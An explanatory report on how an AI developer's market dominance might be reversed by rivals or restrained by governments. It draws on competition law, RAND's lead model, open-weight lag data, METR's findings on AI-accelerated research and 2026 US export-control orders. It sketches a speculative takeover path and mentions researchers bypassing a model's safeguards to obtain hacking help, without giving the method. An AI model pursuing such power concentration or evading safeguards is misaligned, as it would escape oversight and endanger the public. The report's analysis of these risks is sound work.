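# Market and political reversibility of an AI developer's dominance

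## What market and political reversibility mean

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. If one developer drew well ahead of the others, rivals or a state could still end its dominance. Market reversibility is the ability of rivals to catch up with the developer and take its customers. Political reversibility is the ability of a state to restrain the developer, break it up or take it over, whether or not rivals can catch up. Both phrases are descriptive labels, not established terms in the literature.

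A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it. The leading companies keep the weights of their best models private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models.

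*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on whether governments will keep the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could therefore carry away a model that took a vast data centre to train, and a state that seized the data centre might not have the only copy.

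### Dominance and how long it lasts

Competition law has the most exact definitions of dominance. In the United States, monopoly power means substantial market power that is "durable rather than fleeting", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*. The department also quotes the Supreme Court's definition, "the power to control prices or exclude competition". Having such power is not illegal in itself, but it is an offence to wilfully acquire or keep it, as opposed to growing through a better product, business skill or historical accident.

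European Union law prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, and on 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on abuses that shut out competitors, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). Under the guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely below a market share of 40%, according to the law firm White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*. A company with a smaller share can still be dominant, for example if customers depend on it or if its competitors face serious capacity limits, which a chip shortage could cause.

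In AI, dominance is a durable lead in capability or market share that lets a developer set its terms without much regard for rivals or customers. Opinions differ on how long such a lead can last. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the maker of a first-of-its-kind product often has a brief monopoly until competitors respond. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that large training runs have already failed to give any company a lasting lead, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that training costs do not keep rivals out.

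Both arguments draw on a period when people did most of the research. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes why some people expect this to produce a single winner. They argue that once AI systems do nearly all the research, the pace of progress depends on the best systems available, so the leader's advantage must grow at an accelerating rate. This conclusion also assumes that the leader can keep its methods and weights from leaking, and that research doesn't have to wait for something AI cannot speed up, such as new chip factories.

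In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the size of the lead required depends on the period and the opponents, so a technology sufficient for conquest in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. The research institute RAND uses a less drastic term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until followers cannot restore balance soon enough to matter.

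### Four combinations

Rivals may or may not be able to catch up, and a state may or may not be able to act.

| | A state can restrain, divide or take over the developer | No state can do so |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can catch up** | The leading US developers of 2026, which compete closely under one government's jurisdiction | Many small firms selling the services of a downloaded model, run on chips that no government has located |
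| **Rivals cannot catch up** | A developer with an ever-growing lead, whose staff and data centres lie within reach of a court that can divide it | A project that has gained a decisive strategic advantage |

Either the market or the government could reverse the dominance of the leading American developers, and competition among them strengthens the government's position. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* observes that a government with only one capable AI supplier "would have no leverage", because excluding that supplier would leave it with no capability. Losing market reversibility can therefore weaken political reversibility without any change in the law.

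Dominance that the market cannot reverse may still be politically reversible. Suppose one developer's AI does research so well that its lead grows every month, while its offices, engineers and data centres all remain in one country. No rival will match it, but a judge there could order the company to split in two, each half with a copy of the weights and a share of the data centres. Under US antitrust law, the judge would first need proof of an offence, because a monopoly won by a better product is lawful. Utility regulation requires no such proof. *Single Firm Conduct* explains that Americans have traditionally viewed energy utilities as natural monopolies, each with the exclusive right to serve a territory under the oversight of a state commission. Legislators could place an AI monopolist under a similar regime.

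Released weights can produce a competitive market that a state cannot control. Dozens of firms in as many countries could each run the same downloaded model on a few unregistered chips, and customers could switch between them at will. A government that wanted to end the service would have to find every cluster, and Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model that is small enough for unmonitored hardware. For now, this applies only to small operators. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chip performance, and a firm that serves millions of people from one of them is easy to find.

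Nobody could undo a decisive strategic advantage. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note presented as work in progress, sketches a way a project might gain one, which it labels speculative: the first developer of superintelligent AI could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and block competitors by sabotage, persuasion or force. Whether a project could do this depends largely on how fast the intelligence explosion runs, how long it continues and how far it can proceed without outside suppliers. Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government or group of governments to gain such an advantage, because the company's own government starts with far greater hard power, can monitor it, and can take control once the company is plainly becoming too powerful. This check depends on the government monitoring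 the company, understanding what it finds and acting in time.

### Five questions for any claim of reversibility

A claim that a developer's dominance is reversible is incomplete unless it specifies who would reverse it, how, how quickly, what expense or harm that would involve, and what could not be undone even then.

States differ greatly in their power to reverse a developer's dominance. The home state has jurisdiction over the developer's headquarters, staff and main assets, but few countries are home to any frontier developer. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) come from those two countries. Almost every other state gets its access through programming interfaces and cloud services. Kenya's government,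 for example, may have to accept a dominance that the US government could end.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review, places the possible government actions on a continuum from mandatory reporting, through government permission for certain training runs and releases, to classified development under government direction, with formal seizure at the far end. Government actions differ in what they undo. An order to withdraw one model leaves the company's ownership and research intact. Breaking up the company puts the technology into more hands, while a takeover keeps it concentrated but changes who controls it.

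Whether a reversal is fast enough depends on how quickly the developer is progressing. A US export-control order of June 2026 took effect within days, whereas a direct takeover would, according to the Cairo Review, raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that would be difficult to resolve quickly. A few years of litigation may be tolerable if the developer's lead is stable. If the lead were doubling every few months, the company would no longer resemble the one described in the complaint by the time the court ruled.

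A state that takes over an AI developer can damage the capability it wanted. Beijing has ample authority over its AI companies, in the Cairo Review's assessment, but a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers or answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Customers also suffer when a service they have built their work around stops.

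Some effects of a developer's dominance can outlast the remedy. Barnett grades fifteen developments by how far governments could reverse them. Five are rated almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Society's dependence on AI is rated "difficult" to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies is rated reversible. These are one researcher's judgments, and they concern restraining AI in general more than the position of a single firm, but the reasoning about copied knowledge applies to both. Ordinary training spreads many copies of a model across many chips, and nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted them all. Money already paid out is also hard to recover. A court can divide a company, but past salaries, dividends and political donations stay with the people who received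 them. Customers also keep relying on the developer's products, at least until they have retrained staff and rebuilt software. Barnett adds that none of these processes has a clear point of no return, so a government may learn only afterwards that it has passed one.

### Legal power, practical power and willingness

Legal power is what the law permits a state to do to a developer, while practical power is what the state can carry out in time and without unacceptable losses. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) draws a related distinction between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers may take without routine negotiation with groups in society, and infrastructural power is the state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example of a ruler with much despotic power but little infrastructural power is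 the Red Queen, who could order anyone's beheading but had trouble reaching people once they were out of her sight. Leaders of modern democracies have little despotic power but much infrastructural power. They cannot execute opponents on a whim, but they can tax income at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere in the country within the day.

Legal power is not quite the same as despotic power, since a democratic statute is itself negotiated. But as in Mann's distinction, legal power and the ability to apply it vary independently, so a sweeping statute is no evidence that an agency can enforce it. Mann also notes that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones, which is relevant to large companies.

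A state may have both kinds of power and choose to use neither. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015), a study of Latin American politicians who tolerate squatting and street vending, defines forbearance as intentional and revocable leniency toward violations of the law. This means that the state could enforce the law, chooses not to, and could later reverse that choice. Politicians often make this choice for electoral reasons. In the study's survey experiment in Bogotá, 60% of poor voters believed that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, against 25% for a candidate who planned to enforce it. A government whose voters rely on a popular AI product could face a similar temptation.

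Inability and unwillingness to enforce a law look alike from outside, because in both cases the law remains in place but isn't enforced. They need different remedies, since an agency without engineers needs a budget, while a government without the will to act needs pressure from voters or different ministers. Holland notes that governments can blur the difference by withdrawing resources in order to avoid enforcement. Unwillingness can also become inability, because a state cannot easily reverse course after prolonged neglect. In cases of forbearance, politicians keep their leverage by maintaining the information and procedures that enforcement would need. For AI, that would mean knowing where the chips are, what the newest models can do and which officials have authority to act.

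### Why later majorities need the power to revise

Democratic theory gives a reason to care whether a state could act, even if it never does. The legal scholar Hohnerlein, in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, treats the opportunity to contest laws and replace them through new majorities as a crucial feature of democracy. A minority can later become the majority, and that prospect gives the losers of a vote a reason to accept the result. A decision that no later majority can undo removes that prospect for them and for everyone who was too young to vote.

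In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson took this point to its extreme. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and concluded that every law should lapse after 19 years. He applied the principle to perpetual commercial monopolies, among other things. He rejected the objection that each generation can simply repeal the laws it dislikes, writing that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" because factions, bribery, unequal representation and private interests stand in the way. People could therefore have the legal power to repeal a law but lack the practical power to do so. Madison answered, in a passage quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, that improvements made by the dead create an obligation for the living who benefit from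 them. The same consideration would arise in deciding on compensation for a developer's investors.

There are good arguments for some entrenchment. Hohnerlein finds it easier to justify for democratic procedures and individual rights than for economic policy. He also separates constitutional rules, which people design to bind their successors, from factual obstacles to changing the law, which arise as side effects of other decisions. A company's dominance would mostly be a factual obstacle. Even if nobody intended it, a later majority would find it just as hard to change the law as it would under a constitutional rule.

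Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call such cases functional entrenchment, as distinct from formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules. Their example is Social Security, the US public pension programme. No legal barrier protects it from repeal, but it created a large group of beneficiaries who defend it. They add that persistence alone does not prove entrenchment, since an arrangement may last because most people still want it. The test is whether a majority that wanted a change could get one. By that standard, a dominant developer that voters are content to leave alone for fifty years is not politically entrenched if their government could still act against it when they changed their minds.

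## When rivals can catch up with a leading developer

Competitors can end a developer's dominance without a vote or a court order, but they have to learn what the leader knows faster than the leader learns something new, and they need the chips to use that knowledge. The leader's models, customers and income make catching up harder because they all help it make the next advance.

### How rivals catch up

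Rivals can use published research almost for free. Developers announce their results to attract customers and staff, and even a short announcement can reveal a method. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, the researcher Tom Davidson gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of the model's performance against the computing power it used while answering. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made it much easier to build similar systems. He says DeepSeek later built R1 by copying US training techniques and improving on them.

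Staff who leave a leading developer for a rival bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. The developer can demand its documents back, but they will still remember what was in them. If AI systems did most of the research inside the leader's data centres, however, few employees would know anything worth taking to a competitor.

A rival can also learn from a leader's model by training its own model on the outputs. These include answers and, increasingly, records of the steps an AI agent took to finish a task. The leader can ban this practice in its terms of service, but it cannot easily tell a customer who is collecting training data from one who simply uses the model heavily. Rivals still face a delay, because they cannot copy a model's outputs until its developer starts selling access to it.

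Open weights let a company compete without training a model, because it can download one, rent chips and sell the service. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's programming interface had handled at the end of March.

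Customers may leave a leading developer before any rival catches up, since many do not need the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in the comparison, but buyers can easily check the price difference.

All these channels depend on compute, and a latecomer's ability to get it varies by country. The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, more than half of all capacity is less than a year old, so a leader's older data centres give it little protection against a competitor with money to spend. But since 2022, 72% of global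 compute has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China. An American challenger that raises enough capital can buy what the leader buys, while a Chinese one also has to get around US export controls on advanced chips.

### What keeps a leader ahead

Selling a model exposes it to imitation, but the revenue also pays for the next model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue buys compute, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. He calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Anthropic was the challenger for most of that period, so the figures also show that reinvestment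 can help a follower overtake a leader.

A developer learns things from deploying a model that it cannot learn in the laboratory. Users find tasks on which the model fails, and records of successful work can become training data. A developer with more customers collects more of both kinds of information, while a rival with few customers has to buy similar data or do without. Nobody has measured well how large this effect is for advanced AI.

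The feedback loop with the greatest potential is AI research done by AI. The leader can use its best model to develop the next one months before anyone outside the company has access to that model, and it loses no sales by not publishing the results.

A leading developer that keeps its technology to itself gives rivals less to copy, but it also gives up the income that pays for chips. Investors can cover the losses for some years, though this becomes harder as the cost of staying at the frontier rises. Most developers sell access to their models while hiding their methods. The leader could go further and sell only its second-best model, keeping the best for its own research.

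### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a mathematical model of these opposing forces. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, compares two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any job that a person can. He tracks three gaps between them:

- Δx is the gap in technology quality, meaning how much each unit of labour, human or AI, can produce.
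- Δz is the gap in deployment, meaning how much labour AI adds across the economy.
- Δh is the gap in the hardware available to run AI.

Each gap is a difference between natural logarithms. Zero means that the blocs are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The income gap, Δy, follows from technology, deployment and Δκ, the gap in ordinary capital per person:

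Δy = 0.3·Δκ + 0.7·(Δx + Δz)

The 0.3 is capital's share of income. If investment responds immediately and capital costs the same in both blocs, Δκ rises to match the other two gaps, and the equation simplifies to Δy = Δx + Δz.

Three equations then give the yearly change in each gap. In these, λx, λz and λh are single symbols, one for each gap:

- Change in Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)
- Change in Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)
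- Change in Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. In the simulations, they last between three months and two years and then fade.

In the technology equation, λx describes how a technology gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, copying and leaks close the gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. If λx is positive, the leader's better technology helps it pull further ahead, as in an intelligence explosion. β is the strength of learning from deployment, and it multiplies the smaller of Δz and Δh because a bloc learns only from AI it has the hardware to run.

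In the deployment equation, ρ measures how much better technology increases the use of AI, and λz, which is always negative, measures how quickly a deployment lead decays. The τ term slows growth in the deployment gap when that gap exceeds the hardware gap. In the hardware equation, μ is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware, and λh is the rate at which a hardware lead decays.

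Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gap closes if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

Following a lead from deployment to technology and back helps explain the second condition. When both λ values are negative, a deployment gap can sustain a technology gap β/|λx| times its own size, and that technology gap can sustain a deployment gap ρ/|λz| times as large. Multiplying these ratios gives β·ρ/(λx·λz). If the product is below one, the lead shrinks toward zero. If it is above one, the lead grows even though copying erodes both gaps.

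Sytsma gives several illustrative sets of parameters. In the "scaling wall", leads decay quickly and the feedbacks are weak. In the "development flywheel", leads decay almost as quickly, but deployment and technology strongly reinforce each other.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx (technology) | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| λz (deployment) | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| β (learning from deployment) | 0.05 | 0.90 |
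| ρ (technology's effect on deployment) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| λx + λz | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| λx·λz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| β·ρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Outcome | The gap closes | The gap widens |

In the scaling-wall case, the loop returns 8% of the original lead, and the slowest-fading part of the gap halves in about four years. In the flywheel case, the loop returns about 20 times the original lead, so the logarithmic gap doubles roughly once a year. A twofold advantage becomes fourfold after one year, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three.

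This calculation ignores hardware limits, and a bloc whose AI use was growing that fast would soon run out of chips. When hardware limits deployment and investment responds quickly, the lead grows if β·μ exceeds λx·(λh + μ). With the flywheel's values for hardware (λh = −0.2 and μ = 0.1), these come to 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead still grows, but going from a twofold to a 100-fold advantage would take about 12 years instead of less than three. A chip shortage would give followers time, but it would also protect the leader, whose higher income lets it buy more of the scarce hardware.

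### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 20% of them, the lead eventually disappeared. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap grew more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer by the end.

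A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed the share of runs that converged. With a three-month head start and fast investment, 46% of runs reached the 100-fold gap, and with a two-year head start 62% did. The feedbacks determine whether a lead lasts, and the head start mostly affects how large it is by year 20.

About 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). Almost all the others depended on reinvesting income in hardware, and just two came from the development flywheel alone. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on how Sytsma sampled λx. The values were drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made technology self-reinforcing in about 62% of all runs. A fairer comparison is that roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached the 100-fold gap, against about 5% of those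 without it.

The top of that range depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader after rivals copied what they could. These figures give a maximum λx of about 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the maximum would be about 0.2.

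Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One strategy, "full-stack denial", represents measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and their supply chains, which slow the leader's research and hardware build-up. The strong version prevented the 100-fold gap in 11.5% of runs with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of runs without one. A milder strategy, keeping the leader's products out of other markets, prevented it in 0.8% of runs with an explosion and 19.3% of runs without one, even at full strength.

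The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs, because so few reached a 100-fold gap without an intelligence explosion. The 11.5% figure partly reflects how strong Sytsma made the policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which is too little to turn a value of 0.3 negative, so in most of these runs the technology went on reinforcing itself. He did not simulate a policy that stopped automated research altogether. When strong denial started early enough, it prevented the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion runs.

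The model compares economic blocs, not firms, which limits how well its results apply to a single developer. Two laboratories in the same city hire from the same pool of engineers and buy chips from the same suppliers, so knowledge may spread between them much faster than between rival powers. But a firm can coordinate secrecy better than a country full of competing businesses can. The model also leaves out institutional responses, including antitrust action, and assumes that markets are competitive, that the AI does what its operators want, and that the parameters stay constant. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a lead that grows without limit in the model would level off at some very large size.

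### How far behind rivals are in late 2026

The easiest lag to measure is the one between closed and open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

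These lags have not shrunk steadily. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at its release. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next open model appears, so it depends a good deal on when it is measured.

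The distance also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated in July, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A customer who wants help with office software could switch to an open model sooner than one who needs the best defence against hackers.

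The gap between the closed developers is smaller. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 166 points, tied with Claude Fable 5.1. By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. If one of these companies raised its prices sharply, its customers could move to a close competitor without waiting for open models.

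All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. Developers train, test and use a model internally before they release it, so a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If the leader had used a model internally for two months before release, an open-weight model that matched it three months after release would be five months behind the leader's first internal use. Rivals also hold back unreleased models, which may offset some of the difference between two closed laboratories, but a business or government that relies on downloaded weights can use only the models that others publish.

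Internal use matters most when the model is doing research. A company that keeps a system for its own engineers loses some sales, but it gains a period in which nobody else can use the system or train on its outputs. The company's lead could grow during that time without any sign of it in public rankings.

### How faster progress turns the same lag into a larger gap

A three-month lag is short only if the leading developer makes little progress in that time. The best evidence on how quickly a leading developer is moving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

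METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wrote that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that the measurements understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

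METR's rough guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Sudden jumps can also have other causes. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved unusually fast, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, according to a statement quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A rival cannot tell from a jump in scores whether it came from one clever idea, which will probably leak, or from a research process that has become permanently faster.

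Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. This is a sensible precaution, and it shows that Anthropic thinks publishing such details could help rivals catch up. The redactions also leave the public and most governments with a conclusion and little of the reasoning behind it.

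The difference between public and private accounts has already mattered once. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

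If a rival stays the same number of months behind, faster progress widens the gap in capability. One common measure of capability is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If this length doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as its rival can. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models trail closed models by 4.4 months and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models' tasks are therefore 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long. If progress ran twice as fast, the doubling time would fall to 2.75 months, and the same lag would make them 2^1.6, or about three, times as long.

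| Pace of progress | 3-month lag | 4.4-month lag | 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace (doubling in 5.5 months) | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 3.1 times |
| Twice as fast | 2.1 times | 3.0 times | 5.1 times |
| Three times as fast | 3.1 times | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

These figures are illustrative. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on an index of benchmark scores, and growth in task length may not speed up by the same factor. The table also assumes that rivals accelerate along with the leader, which keeps the lag constant. If the leader doubled its pace while a rival 4.4 months behind continued at the old one, then after a year the rival would be about eight months behind and the leader's tasks would be almost eight times as long as the rival's.

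If everyone's progress doubles in speed, a rival has to halve its lag to stay equally close in capability. It may manage this if its own AI helps it copy and test ideas, but doing so is much harder if the delay comes from building a data centre or negotiating for chips. If the leader's model can complete tasks three times as long as the follower's can, the follower may still not lose many customers, provided most of their work consists of tasks that both models can finish. The difference matters more in AI research, where a system that can work alone for longer may help to widen the lead.

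### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's Davidson applies the same arithmetic to whole economies. In recent history, countries have grown roughly exponentially, and when two of them grow at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. Davidson argues that advanced AI could change this by letting a country use its output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour then produces more output. Growth would speed up, and an early lead would widen over time.

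He illustrates this with a leader whose economy is 50% larger than a follower's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If both later reach a stage at which output doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead will amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy will be 128 times as large as the follower's. The gap widens this much even though the follower makes no mistake and follows exactly the same path.

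Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could in principle form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow all the others combined. He considers this possible for a leader in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Every country depends on foreign suppliers, especially for advanced chips, but he thinks a leader might accept a temporary loss of output while it replaced them.

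Davidson finds most convincing the objection that the leader's technology would spread to its rivals. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did during their years of rapid growth. American companies would want to sell AI services, robots and chips abroad, and every sale would give foreign engineers something to study. To prevent this, the government would have to block profitable exports on a very large scale. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's export controls against authoritarian states.

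Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that diffusion would be too slow to matter, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If an intelligence explosion let one country advance at 100 times the normal pace, its rivals would not copy it 100 times faster. A six-month delay would then equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and the copied product would be obsolete before it reached the market. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems in a guarded data centre would hold the important knowledge, leaving few people to bribe or hire.

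Davidson answers that followers would also have AI, which should speed up copying a finished product at least as much as inventing one. Kokotajlo accepts this for followers with equally good AI. He argues that followers whose AI was six months behind would copy faster than people can, but still far more slowly than the leader advanced. Davidson grants that a follower might well fail to keep up in such a fast explosion, but adds that it could recover if software progress then levelled off while the leader still needed years to build factories and robots. Suppliers might help it recover. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, could demand a large share of the leader's gains, or wait a few months and work with the follower instead.

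Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly the physical economy can expand, as Davidson's discussion of whether a single company could outgrow the world shows. A company can control its own sales, so diffusion would be less of a problem for it than for a country. But it would need to own more than half of the world's productive capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it bought $1 trillion worth and had nine months before a competitor matched its AI, that capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, as he originally estimated for the period just after human-level AI, the company would have less than $2 trillion when the competitor caught up. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the company might by then have AI well beyond human level, but he still considers it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world,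 even if its government did not intervene.

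## How governments restrain a developer by order

A government can restrain a leading developer in a day, while rivals need months to catch up with it. The government's quickest tool is an order that an official issues to a single company under existing law. The official does not first have to prove an offence in court, and the company usually has to obey while it disputes the order. The US government issued two such orders against Anthropic in 2026. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain, and in June the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's two most capable models.

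### The export-control order of June 2026

The June order concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to the general public. Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards and went to a limited group of users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

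Export controls usually apply to published lists of goods and technologies that need a licence to be sent abroad. The Commerce Department instead used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter of 12 June required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including inside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

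The government's stated concern was hacking. A US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone using the method could have the model search for unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

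Anthropic announced on the day of the letter that it had switched off both models for all customers, although the letter restricted only foreigners. The company said it could not block foreign users alone at such short notice. Checking the nationality of everyone who logged in would not have been enough, because businesses had built the models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents. A request from an American firm's account might come from an engineer in Toronto or a Canadian citizen working in Ohio. Customers lost Anthropic's best models but could still use older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

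The legal basis for the letter was weak in places. The department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for citing the rule, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

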